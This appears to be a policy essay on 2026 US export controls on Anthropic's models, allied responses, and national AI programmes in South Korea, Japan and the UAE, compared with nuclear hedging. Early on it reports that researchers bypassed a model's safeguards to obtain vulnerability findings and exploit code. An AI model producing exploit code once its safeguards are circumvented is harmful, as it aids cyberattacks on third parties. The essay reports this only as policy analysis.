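Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. But the immediate trigger was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write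 code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later ran the exploit test on eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

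If Anthropic's tests are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable kept very little from China. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but the government did not publish its own evidence, so outsiders could not compare it with Anthropic's. Politics may also have influenced the order. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

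According to Semafor, the US government was also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Being based in an allied country evidently did not settle whether a company could be trusted with the model.

Anthropic got the controls lifted after it trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards. Macron and other leaders had asked Washington to restore access, but nothing in the public record shows that their requests made a difference.

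### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security, the department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. The letters let the department act immediately, without first publishing a rule.

The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in listed countries. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

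It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. Sending someone the weights probably is, but a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer. American law treats some transfers inside the country as "deemed exports" to the recipient's home country, but these involve the release of technology or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, a change that would hardly be necessary if the law already covered it.

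Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend its position. The department could argue that access gives away part of the technology because it allows distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay replies that the mere possibility of laborious copying has not counted as a release before. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

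Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers, such as help with building hacking tools, might qualify as technology under export law, which defines the term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This reading better fits the government's stated fears. Its weakness is that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, including every harmless answer they might give.

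An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Even a strong legal case offers a foreign government little short-term protection, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court would probably have taken weeks or months to rule.

### How allies reacted

Three days after the cut-off, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He urged Washington not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if it switched access on and off. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) described talks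 about supplying the models through "trusted partners" abroad.

Macron was asking for reassurance while also hedging, as Japanese and South Korean leaders have done over nuclear weapons. He was in a weaker position to ask, however, because the United States has treaties that commit it to defend France, Japan and South Korea, but none that commits it to supply them with AI models.

The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews (2026). The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the cut-off was a further step towards making such interruptions normal. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reported a complaint by the British MP Al Carns that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable.

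Fable had been available for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it. Losing Mythos 5 was probably worse for the few foreign organisations using it to find flaws in their own systems. Allied governments reacted mainly to learning that Washington would withdraw access at all, and without warning them.

### Licensed, improvised, or both?

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still laid the groundwork for a mandatory system, because it required the government to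 develop a test for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Some argue that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, because the government stopped one company from supplying its models, got another to delay a launch, chose which customers could have early access, and decided when both companies could sell to everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a progressive think tank that distrusts Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the right.

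Others think US control over access is too inconsistent to be called a system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the directive arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold and came after the model was already in use. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, what would get the controls lifted and who would decide. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) contains a dozen such questions, most of which would already have public answers under a working licensing system.

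The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported, but kept it secret. Later that month, the deputy director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency has a key role in the testing, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), but the deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* objects that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers.

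In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, over documents the group had sued for under freedom of information law. In early November the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Foreign governments had no published rules to plan around at the start of December 2026.

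The US government has shown that it can decide who uses an American model, but it has not said how it will decide. In June 2026, no ally could have predicted which models it would lose, for how long, or how to get them back. The Framework for AI Diffusion was more predictable, since Poland could have used it to estimate how many chips it would be able to buy by 2027.

Access to chips has therefore been more tiered than access to models. Chip licence rules still treated Japan, the Gulf states and China differently after the Framework ended. By contrast, everyone outside the United States lost access to Fable on the same day, and anyone could use it again from 1 July. Differences in access lasted longer for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and for new models before their release.

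Even there, the ranking differed from the Framework's, which in 2025 put 18 allies in the top group alongside the United States. In June 2026 the top group consisted of American institutions, and France had no more right to the models than India. Britain may have lost standing too. IPPR's *Locked in*, published in November, says the United States asked AI companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

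The quick reversal is evidence against a lasting hierarchy. Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) sees a restrictive regime beginning and expects tighter limits if progress speeds up and the best models pull further ahead of cheap alternatives. If the gap stays small, the United States would lose customers by withholding a model without denying foreigners much.

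### China as the other supplier

The cheap alternatives come largely from China. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, which an American order to a company like Anthropic cannot switch off. They are weaker than the best closed models, at least at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report a British and American government assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. (The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.)

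China could withhold its models too. It already restricts exports of some AI technology, and in 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok. The Chinese government could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, but it could tell companies to stop publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski say the open-weight hedge is more capable, and more exposed to politics, than people commonly assume.

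## National AI models in Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have large nuclear industries and American protection but no nuclear weapons. They are also among the most active builders of AI capacity outside the United States and China. The Framework for AI Diffusion put them in its top group, which had no national cap on chips. Yet both governments were paying for domestic models before June 2026, when the United States cut off access to Anthropic's newest models.

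### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its independent foundation model project in June 2025. Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The project's target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Teams compete in rounds for government support, mainly chips.

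| Date | Ministry's decision | Teams remaining |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chose five teams | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud, NC AI |
| January 2026 | Cut Naver Cloud and NC AI | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| February 2026 | Added Motif Technologies | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif |
| August 2026 | Cut Motif | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| February 2027 (planned) | Choose two finalists | |

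For the second half of 2026, the ministry raised its support for each team from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* ("120 billion won in GPU support for three 'national team AI' teams"), quotes an official who valued the support at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, based on six months' rent.

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online database from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips that it had bought itself, using about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so A.X K1 needed about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the 10^26 at which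 the Framework would have begun to control a closed model's weights. SK Telecom published the weights for anyone to use.

### What counts as built from scratch

The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had trained themselves, and in January 2026 the teams' rivals began to question whether they had done so. The head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up outside the contest, alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, because some of the two models' weights were very similar. Upstage showed its training records at a public session the next day. Other engineers pointed out that weights of the type compared often look alike in unrelated models, and the head of Sionic AI apologised.

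The complaint against Naver Cloud was better founded. Naver acknowledged using a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to turn images into numbers its language model could process, but argued that the encoder was a standard part and that it had built the core of the model itself. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source designs and software, but expected them to start from blank weights and do the training themselves. It ruled that Naver had not met this condition. NC AI was eliminated because of its scores.

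Naver's use of Alibaba's encoder would have made little difference in a cut-off, since Alibaba could not have recalled a file that Naver already held. The rule requiring training from scratch makes more sense if the government wants the skill to build the next model. Levite's definition of nuclear hedging likewise requires the option to rest on a country's own technical capacity. A government might also distrust foreign weights because it can't fully check them for hidden behaviour. But training from scratch also creates experienced engineers and companies with something to sell, so the rule is just as useful for industrial policy.

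### How far the Korean models trail

In the August 2026 round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessments for 35 and user assessments for 25. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives each team's score on the index.

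| Model | Developer | Index score | Relative to Motif 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | 100% |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 37 | 79% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 74% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | 66% |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The top model must therefore have scored at least 47, so none of the three surviving models can have scored more than 79 percent as high. Even Motif 3 would have met the 95 percent target on this index only if the top model scored below 50.

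The ministry said the gap to the world's top models had narrowed since the first round, but officials still place the Korean models behind the best open-weight ones. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the third round aimed to bring them closer to the open-weight models used globally. According to 서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* ("Deputy Prime Minister Bae: the foundation model project continues, and we will also attempt frontier AI"), he had written a week earlier that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models. A Korean ministry or company that lost access to American models could therefore download a Chinese model that would be a stronger substitute than a Korean model, at least for general use.

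The ministry eliminated Motif, the team with the highest index score, because its model did worse on usability and practical application. The scoring made this possible because the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart in the whole benchmark category, even though Motif led LG by 16 points on the index. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores. Some critics had suspected teams of tuning their models to the test, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

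Several Korean experts wanted the index to count for less in the next round. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* ("How to run the third evaluation"; 서, 2026), Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that if a foreign leaderboard counted for too much, companies would use the national budget to climb it. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argued that a Korean sovereign model has to be reasonably intelligent and also suit the country's manufacturing, language, culture and security needs.

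### A second and much larger project

By October 2026 the government had concluded that the contest would not produce a leading model, and it announced a separate frontier AI project with a proposed 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in public investment. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. The state would take an equity stake, and participating companies would have to match its money. Companies outside the current three teams can also compete for the funding, according to Jie (2026) in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*. 이 (2026) reported in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모* ("Government to invite bids for 4.7 trillion won frontier AI project in December") that bidding would open once parliament passed the 2027 budget.

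The project aims below the frontier, despite its name. In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* ("Vice Minister Ryu: the foundation model project will continue, with a new frontier AI project"), 안 (2026) reported that Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called competing on equal terms with American companies unrealistic and hoped for a model close to China's best open ones. In *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편* ("Foundation model project splits into frontier AI and industrial use"), 박 (2026) described the goal more ambitiously, as surpassing open models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

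The cost of reaching either goal keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a leading model costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much to build as one did a year earlier. If that continues, the price of a leading model today would cover about 30 to 50 percent of the cost of one a year later. They think most states can realistically control how they run and deploy models, but cannot keep training new ones at the leaders' pace.

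Critics also doubt that South Korea needs two projects. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to drop the national foundation model as soon as a better Korean one exists. The ministry responds that the older project will now focus on models for particular industries.

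### Japan's computing, models and chip factory

Up to 2025 Japan put far more public money into chips and data centres than into models. Its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government subsidise goods and services that Japan depends on and that foreign action could disrupt. The government made semiconductors and cloud services eligible that December. In April 2024 the economy ministry, METI, used this scheme to approve up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies to build AI computing capacity, including about 50 billion yen for the data-centre operator Sakura Internet. It approved up to 42.1 billion yen more for SoftBank the next month. A public research institute also runs ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer that opened in January 2025 and has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips.

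METI's programme for models, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), began in February 2024. It pays for developers' computing time and, unlike the Korean contest, supports many teams at once. Its first round supported several models trained from scratch:

- PLaMo-100B, from a subsidiary of the Tokyo company Preferred Networks
- a 100-billion-parameter model from the start-up Stockmark
- LLM-jp-3 172B, which the National Institute of Informatics released in December 2024

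Other Japanese groups adapt foreign models. The Swallow project at the Institute of Science Tokyo, for example, trains Meta's Llama further on Japanese text.

In December 2025 the Japanese government was planning a project closer to South Korea's frontier project. It intended to provide about 1 trillion yen over five years to a new company that would train a model of about a trillion parameters. SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among the expected participants. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts Japan and South Korea among four countries trying to build frontier models from scratch.

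In August 2026, South Korea's Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. Any Japanese model on the index must therefore have scored lower, which also puts Japan behind any Chinese open-weight models in the top nine. The index is in English and measures only general ability, so a model that trails on it may still be good at Japanese.

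The Japanese government has committed much more money to the chipmaker Rapidus, about 1.7 trillion yen by March 2025. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank, founded Rapidus with 7.3 billion yen in 2022. In Hokkaido, it is trying to make 2-nanometre chips, which would be among the most advanced in the world. It produced working prototype transistors in July 2025 and planned to start mass production in 2027.

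Even if Rapidus succeeds, it will make chips that other companies design. Japan would still need a competitive AI chip design and would have to buy much of the specialised memory from abroad. Rapidus' manufacturing process comes from IBM, and its most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML. Rapidus would protect Japan mainly against losing the chips made in Taiwan, rather than against an American order to switch off a model.

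### What the two countries still get from abroad

About 83 percent of the public money for South Korea's frontier project is for Nvidia hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies. SK Group is building a large data centre in Ulsan with Amazon's cloud business. Amazon and the American chipmaker AMD have invested in Upstage. The vice minister said in October 2026 that the government had not yet decided whether to allow foreign investment in the frontier project.

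Japan's position is similar. Nvidia has invested in Sakana AI, another developer that GENIAC supported. SoftBank benefits from METI's computing subsidies but is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so it profits when Japanese customers use American models.

South Korea has bargaining power because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's AI chips require. Two days after the cut-off in June, Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for Seoul to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage and to develop its own foundation model. Carrying out a threat to withhold memory would hurt Korean exporters too.

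Dependence of this kind is common. The database that describes A.X K1 is the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS published in April 2026. It excludes the United States and China. Its method document, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), sets three conditions for including a project:

- The government must contribute something material and document it.
- The project must explicitly treat domestic AI as a strategic asset for security, the economy, or language and culture.
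- It must involve substantial infrastructure, models or data. For projects with published budgets, the minimum public contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data.

The index counts infrastructure only if it is inside the country or region, but the owner can be foreign. It excludes contracts that only buy access to commercial AI.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted projects in 67 countries. The August update listed 184 projects, up from 139 in 56 jurisdictions in the April edition. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so Japan's high rank may partly reflect spending that is only planned.

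More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August, which could mean growing independence or just less disclosure. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence on American technology from one layer to another. It also finds that all the models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier.

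In a crisis, depending on foreign chips is less immediately dangerous than depending on a hosted model. Even if the United States blocked new chip shipments, a Korean data centre could keep running A.X K1 on the chips it already had.

### Telling a hedge from an industrial policy

CNAS (2026) argued in February that many countries developing AI were hedging against the possibility that Washington would change the rules or restrict access. Its index can't measure how many were hedging, because a project qualifies if it serves any one of the three national interests, so a subsidy for a shipbuilding model would count the same as an emergency reserve for the army.

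Officials' statements are only moderate evidence of hedging, since an export-control scare is a good argument for any technology budget. Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI policy official in Seoul, came closest to describing a fallback. In August 2026, he cited the order against Mythos 5, said that controls on frontier models could return at any time, and said that South Korea had to keep building its own capabilities (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ryu has called the planned frontier model a national security and strategic asset. Bae has justified it by citing cybersecurity threats and unsolved problems facing humanity. For the older project, he talks about getting industry and the public sector to use Korean models every day, which is a different purpose from holding one in reserve.

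What governments pay for and how they choose the winners is harder to dress up. The three motives should lead to different choices:

| Choice | Hedge | Industrial policy | Language and culture policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wins | The most capable that the state can run alone | The one most likely to find customers | The best in the national language |
| Foreign base model | Acceptable for a short cut-off | Less useful, since local firms learn less | Acceptable |
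| Idle capacity | Worth paying for | Wasteful | Unnecessary |
| Response to a foreign cut-off | More money and faster work | Little change | Little change |

Idle computing capacity is probably the best indicator that a government is hedging. Only a government that expects to lose access to foreign models has a reason to reserve chips, plan how to move hospitals and ministries to the domestic model, and rehearse the switch.

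By this test, South Korea's original project is mainly an industrial policy. The ministry began it a year before the cut-off and eliminated the most capable model partly because it was less usable. Usability would matter in an emergency too, so the elimination doesn't rule out hedging. The government's reply to its critics is stronger evidence. Lee Seong-yeob objected that people will prefer a better model, which is a serious problem for a product but matters little for a reserve that nobody expects to use in normal times. The ministry could have defended the project as a reserve, but it promised more industrial customers instead.

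The frontier project looks more like a hedge. If it meets its goal of roughly matching China's open models, South Korea would have a substitute that no foreign government had supplied, and officials justify the project partly on national security grounds. But they date their change of mind to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Mythos, two months before anyone lost access, so they may have been reacting to how far ahead the leading developers were. The budget pays for chips and training data, and the equity stake is meant to earn the public a return. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that a fund combining state and private money will also put more than 10 trillion won into AI-related industries in 2027.

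Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, uses "hedging" in another sense that may also fit South Korea. Tran studies middle powers that delay choosing a side to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. Korean companies that buy Nvidia's chips and run Chinese open-weight models already use technology from both countries, though the government may not have planned this.

Japan's computing subsidies have the clearest legal link to hedging, because the Act behind them is meant to guard against supply disruptions. But they came before both the Framework and the 2026 cut-off, so they cannot have been a response to either. Rapidus is partly insurance against losing access to Taiwanese chips and partly an attempt to revive an industry that Japan once led. The case for calling Japan's models a hedge is weaker. GENIAC supports many developers and aims to raise their skills, which suggests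 industrial policy, and much of the work on adapting Llama aims to improve its Japanese.

South Korea's selection in February 2027 should provide better evidence of whether its programme is a deliberate hedge. It will be one if the contracts require the winners to keep supplying the government during a foreign cut-off, or set aside chips for that purpose. If the contracts cover only customers, exports and investment returns, South Korea may still end up with a usable fallback, much as Japan acquired tonnes of plutonium from a programme it ran mainly for energy.

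## The United Arab Emirates: access in exchange for limits

Japan and South Korea buy American chips but also pay for domestic models they could fall back on. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has put more effort into becoming a country that the United States is willing to supply. It accepted American limits on its nuclear programme in 2009 and on its AI hardware from 2024. It gave up the most sensitive nuclear technology under the 2009 deal, but it still trains its own AI models.

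### Reactors without enrichment

In 2008 the UAE published a nuclear energy policy that ruled out domestic enrichment and reprocessing, so the country would buy its fuel abroad. American companies can't export reactors or fuel to a country unless it has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, called a "123 agreement" after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The United States and the UAE signed one in January 2009 but soon reopened it, mainly to make the Emirati policy legally binding.

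Article 7 of the final *Agreement for Cooperation* (U.S. Government, 2009) bars the UAE from having any enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory. Obama wrote in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) that no U.S. partner had accepted such a ban in this kind of agreement before, and that it could be a model for the region. Non-proliferation specialists came to call the ban the "gold standard". The UAE also had to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports.

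The agreement runs for 30 years, but Article 7 continues to apply for as long as American-supplied nuclear items remain in the country. If the UAE seriously violates the main terms, the United States can stop cooperating, demand its material and equipment back, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. But the United States must consider whether the violation was deliberate, try to give the UAE a chance to correct an accidental one, and pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. It also promised to do what was feasible to keep the UAE supplied with fuel.

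In December 2009 the UAE ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium. The Korean design contained American technology, so the sale needed US approval. Construction at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi, began in 2012, and the fourth reactor entered commercial service in 2024. The plant has a capacity of about 5,600 megawatts and supplies roughly a quarter of the country's electricity. Its spent fuel contains plutonium, but the UAE has no plant that could extract it and has promised not to build one. It is therefore much further from being able to build a bomb than Japan, or even South Korea.

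### The reopening clause and the Saudi agreement

The UAE got some protection in case the United States offered a neighbour better terms. In a minute attached to the 2009 agreement, the United States confirmed that Emirati terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour does get better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for consultations on amending its own agreement to match.

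This is weaker than a right to renegotiate, though commentators often describe it as one, as the researcher Nour Eid did in an interview with DW. The agreement can change only if both governments consent, so Washington could hold the consultations and then refuse any change. The UAE could fairly accuse the United States of breaking a promise, but Article 7 would still bind the UAE.

The Times of Israel's *UAE to US lawmaker* reports that the congressman Ed Royce recalled the Emirati ambassador telling him, after the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching, that America's friends would now want a right to enrich too. Dawn reported that Royce also said the ambassador had told him the UAE "no longer felt bound" by the 2009 commitments. But Royce opposed the Iran deal, and the UAE's embassy said its government had not formally changed its position. The clause probably didn't apply anyway, because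 it covers American nuclear cooperation agreements and the Iran deal was not one.

Saudi Arabia's new agreement is a much clearer test. The two governments announced the end of negotiations in November 2025 and signed the agreement on 22 July 2026. Its terms are looser than the UAE's in several ways:

| | UAE (2009) | Saudi Arabia (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Prohibited | Possible, up to 20 percent, subject to a joint study |
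| Additional Protocol | Required | Not required |
| Extra inspections | IAEA access under the Protocol | Bilateral arrangement, apparently only for sites involved in American cooperation |
| Unpublished terms | None in the agreement itself | Two classified side letters |

The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that these terms make a Saudi bomb more likely, and notes that Saudi officials have openly threatened to match any Iranian weapon. The two-year joint study will examine whether enriching uranium in the kingdom makes commercial sense.

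After the signing, President Trump said the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and other Arab states recognised Israel. Davenport (2026) wrote in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that this made the deal's future uncertain. But the text Trump sent to Congress in August does not include this condition. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to come into force in December, though the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could make it harder to carry out.

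Saudi Arabia therefore got better terms by holding out for more than a decade. But it still has no nuclear power station, while the UAE had four reactors running two years before the Saudis signed. Whether the UAE made a mistake depends on how much it wanted the option to enrich. It has shown little sign of wanting that option for its own sake, but rivalry with Saudi Arabia could change that. Ganapathy (2026), in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, does not expect the UAE to renegotiate immediately but thinks it would react if Saudi Arabia started to enrich. The clause was supposed to discourage Washington from offering a neighbour better terms. Washington has now offered them, so the UAE can cite the clause to ask for enrichment too.

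### Falcon and the break with Chinese suppliers

The UAE's best-known AI models are the Falcon series from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre. In September 2023, the institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters, trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as South Korea's A.X K1 needed more than two years later. The institute used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, so even this early national model depended on an American company's computers.

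Later Falcon models have been much smaller. The largest in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters, so it takes less compute to run. In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's AI university and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, which was built on Alibaba's Qwen. In December, the university released K2-V2, which it trained from scratch. All of these models are below the frontier.

G42 builds much of the UAE's AI infrastructure. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 used to buy equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance. American officials worried that China could get American technology through G42.

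In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. By early 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April and took a seat on its board, with security assurances that the American and Emirati governments had helped to arrange. G42 had to choose between American and Chinese technology before it got large numbers of American chips.

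### Five gigawatts announced, none yet in service

In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) put its planned size at 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42 is building this data centre, Stargate UAE, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*.

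| Part of the project | Power | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5,000 MW | Planned |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | Partly built |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | Construction finished, testing under way |

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the two finished buildings were entering commissioning, so they were not yet in normal service. They make up 4 percent of the planned campus. In December 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* quoted a promise that they would be ready by September 2026. But the original target was the end of 2026, so the delay is small. The research group Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach its full gigawatt around 2028.

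The UAE may not build the rest of the campus as originally planned. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relayed a Reuters report that the UAE would replace the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones because Iran had named the campus as a target. Hosting an American-run data centre can bring the UAE closer to Washington, but it can also make the country more of a target for Washington's enemies.

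### Chip licences and their conditions

The May 2025 announcement did not license any chips. News reports at the time described a preliminary understanding under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The approvals made public by the end of 2025 were much smaller. Microsoft said it had licences to import the equivalent of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, about a third of its reported annual share. It gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance on the same day.

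The Commerce Department does not publish individual licences, so outsiders know the conditions only in outline. G42 must meet strict requirements for protecting the chips and reporting on them. The UAE promised to bring its rules closer to American ones and stop the technology from reaching other countries. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. G42 can own data centres, but American companies are to run most of the computing, and most of the capacity is for American companies and their customers.

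Neither government has announced a limit on the models the UAE may train. A true equivalent of Article 7 would be a promise not to train models above a certain size, and Washington probably saw little need for one while Emirati models were so far behind American ones. The conditions mainly cover chips, which the United States can count and withhold.

### Who can cut off what

The nuclear agreement sets out when the United States may stop supplying the UAE and what it must do first. The public announcements about the AI partnership contain nothing similar. The practical differences are just as large:

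| What the UAE uses | Who could stop it | How quickly | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported reactor fuel | The supplier's government | A year or more before the reactors ran short | Fuel already loaded, other suppliers |
| Hosted American models | Washington or the developer | Hours | Falcon, K2 and foreign open-weight models |
| Chips run by American companies | Washington, through those companies | Probably hours or days | Buildings and electricity |
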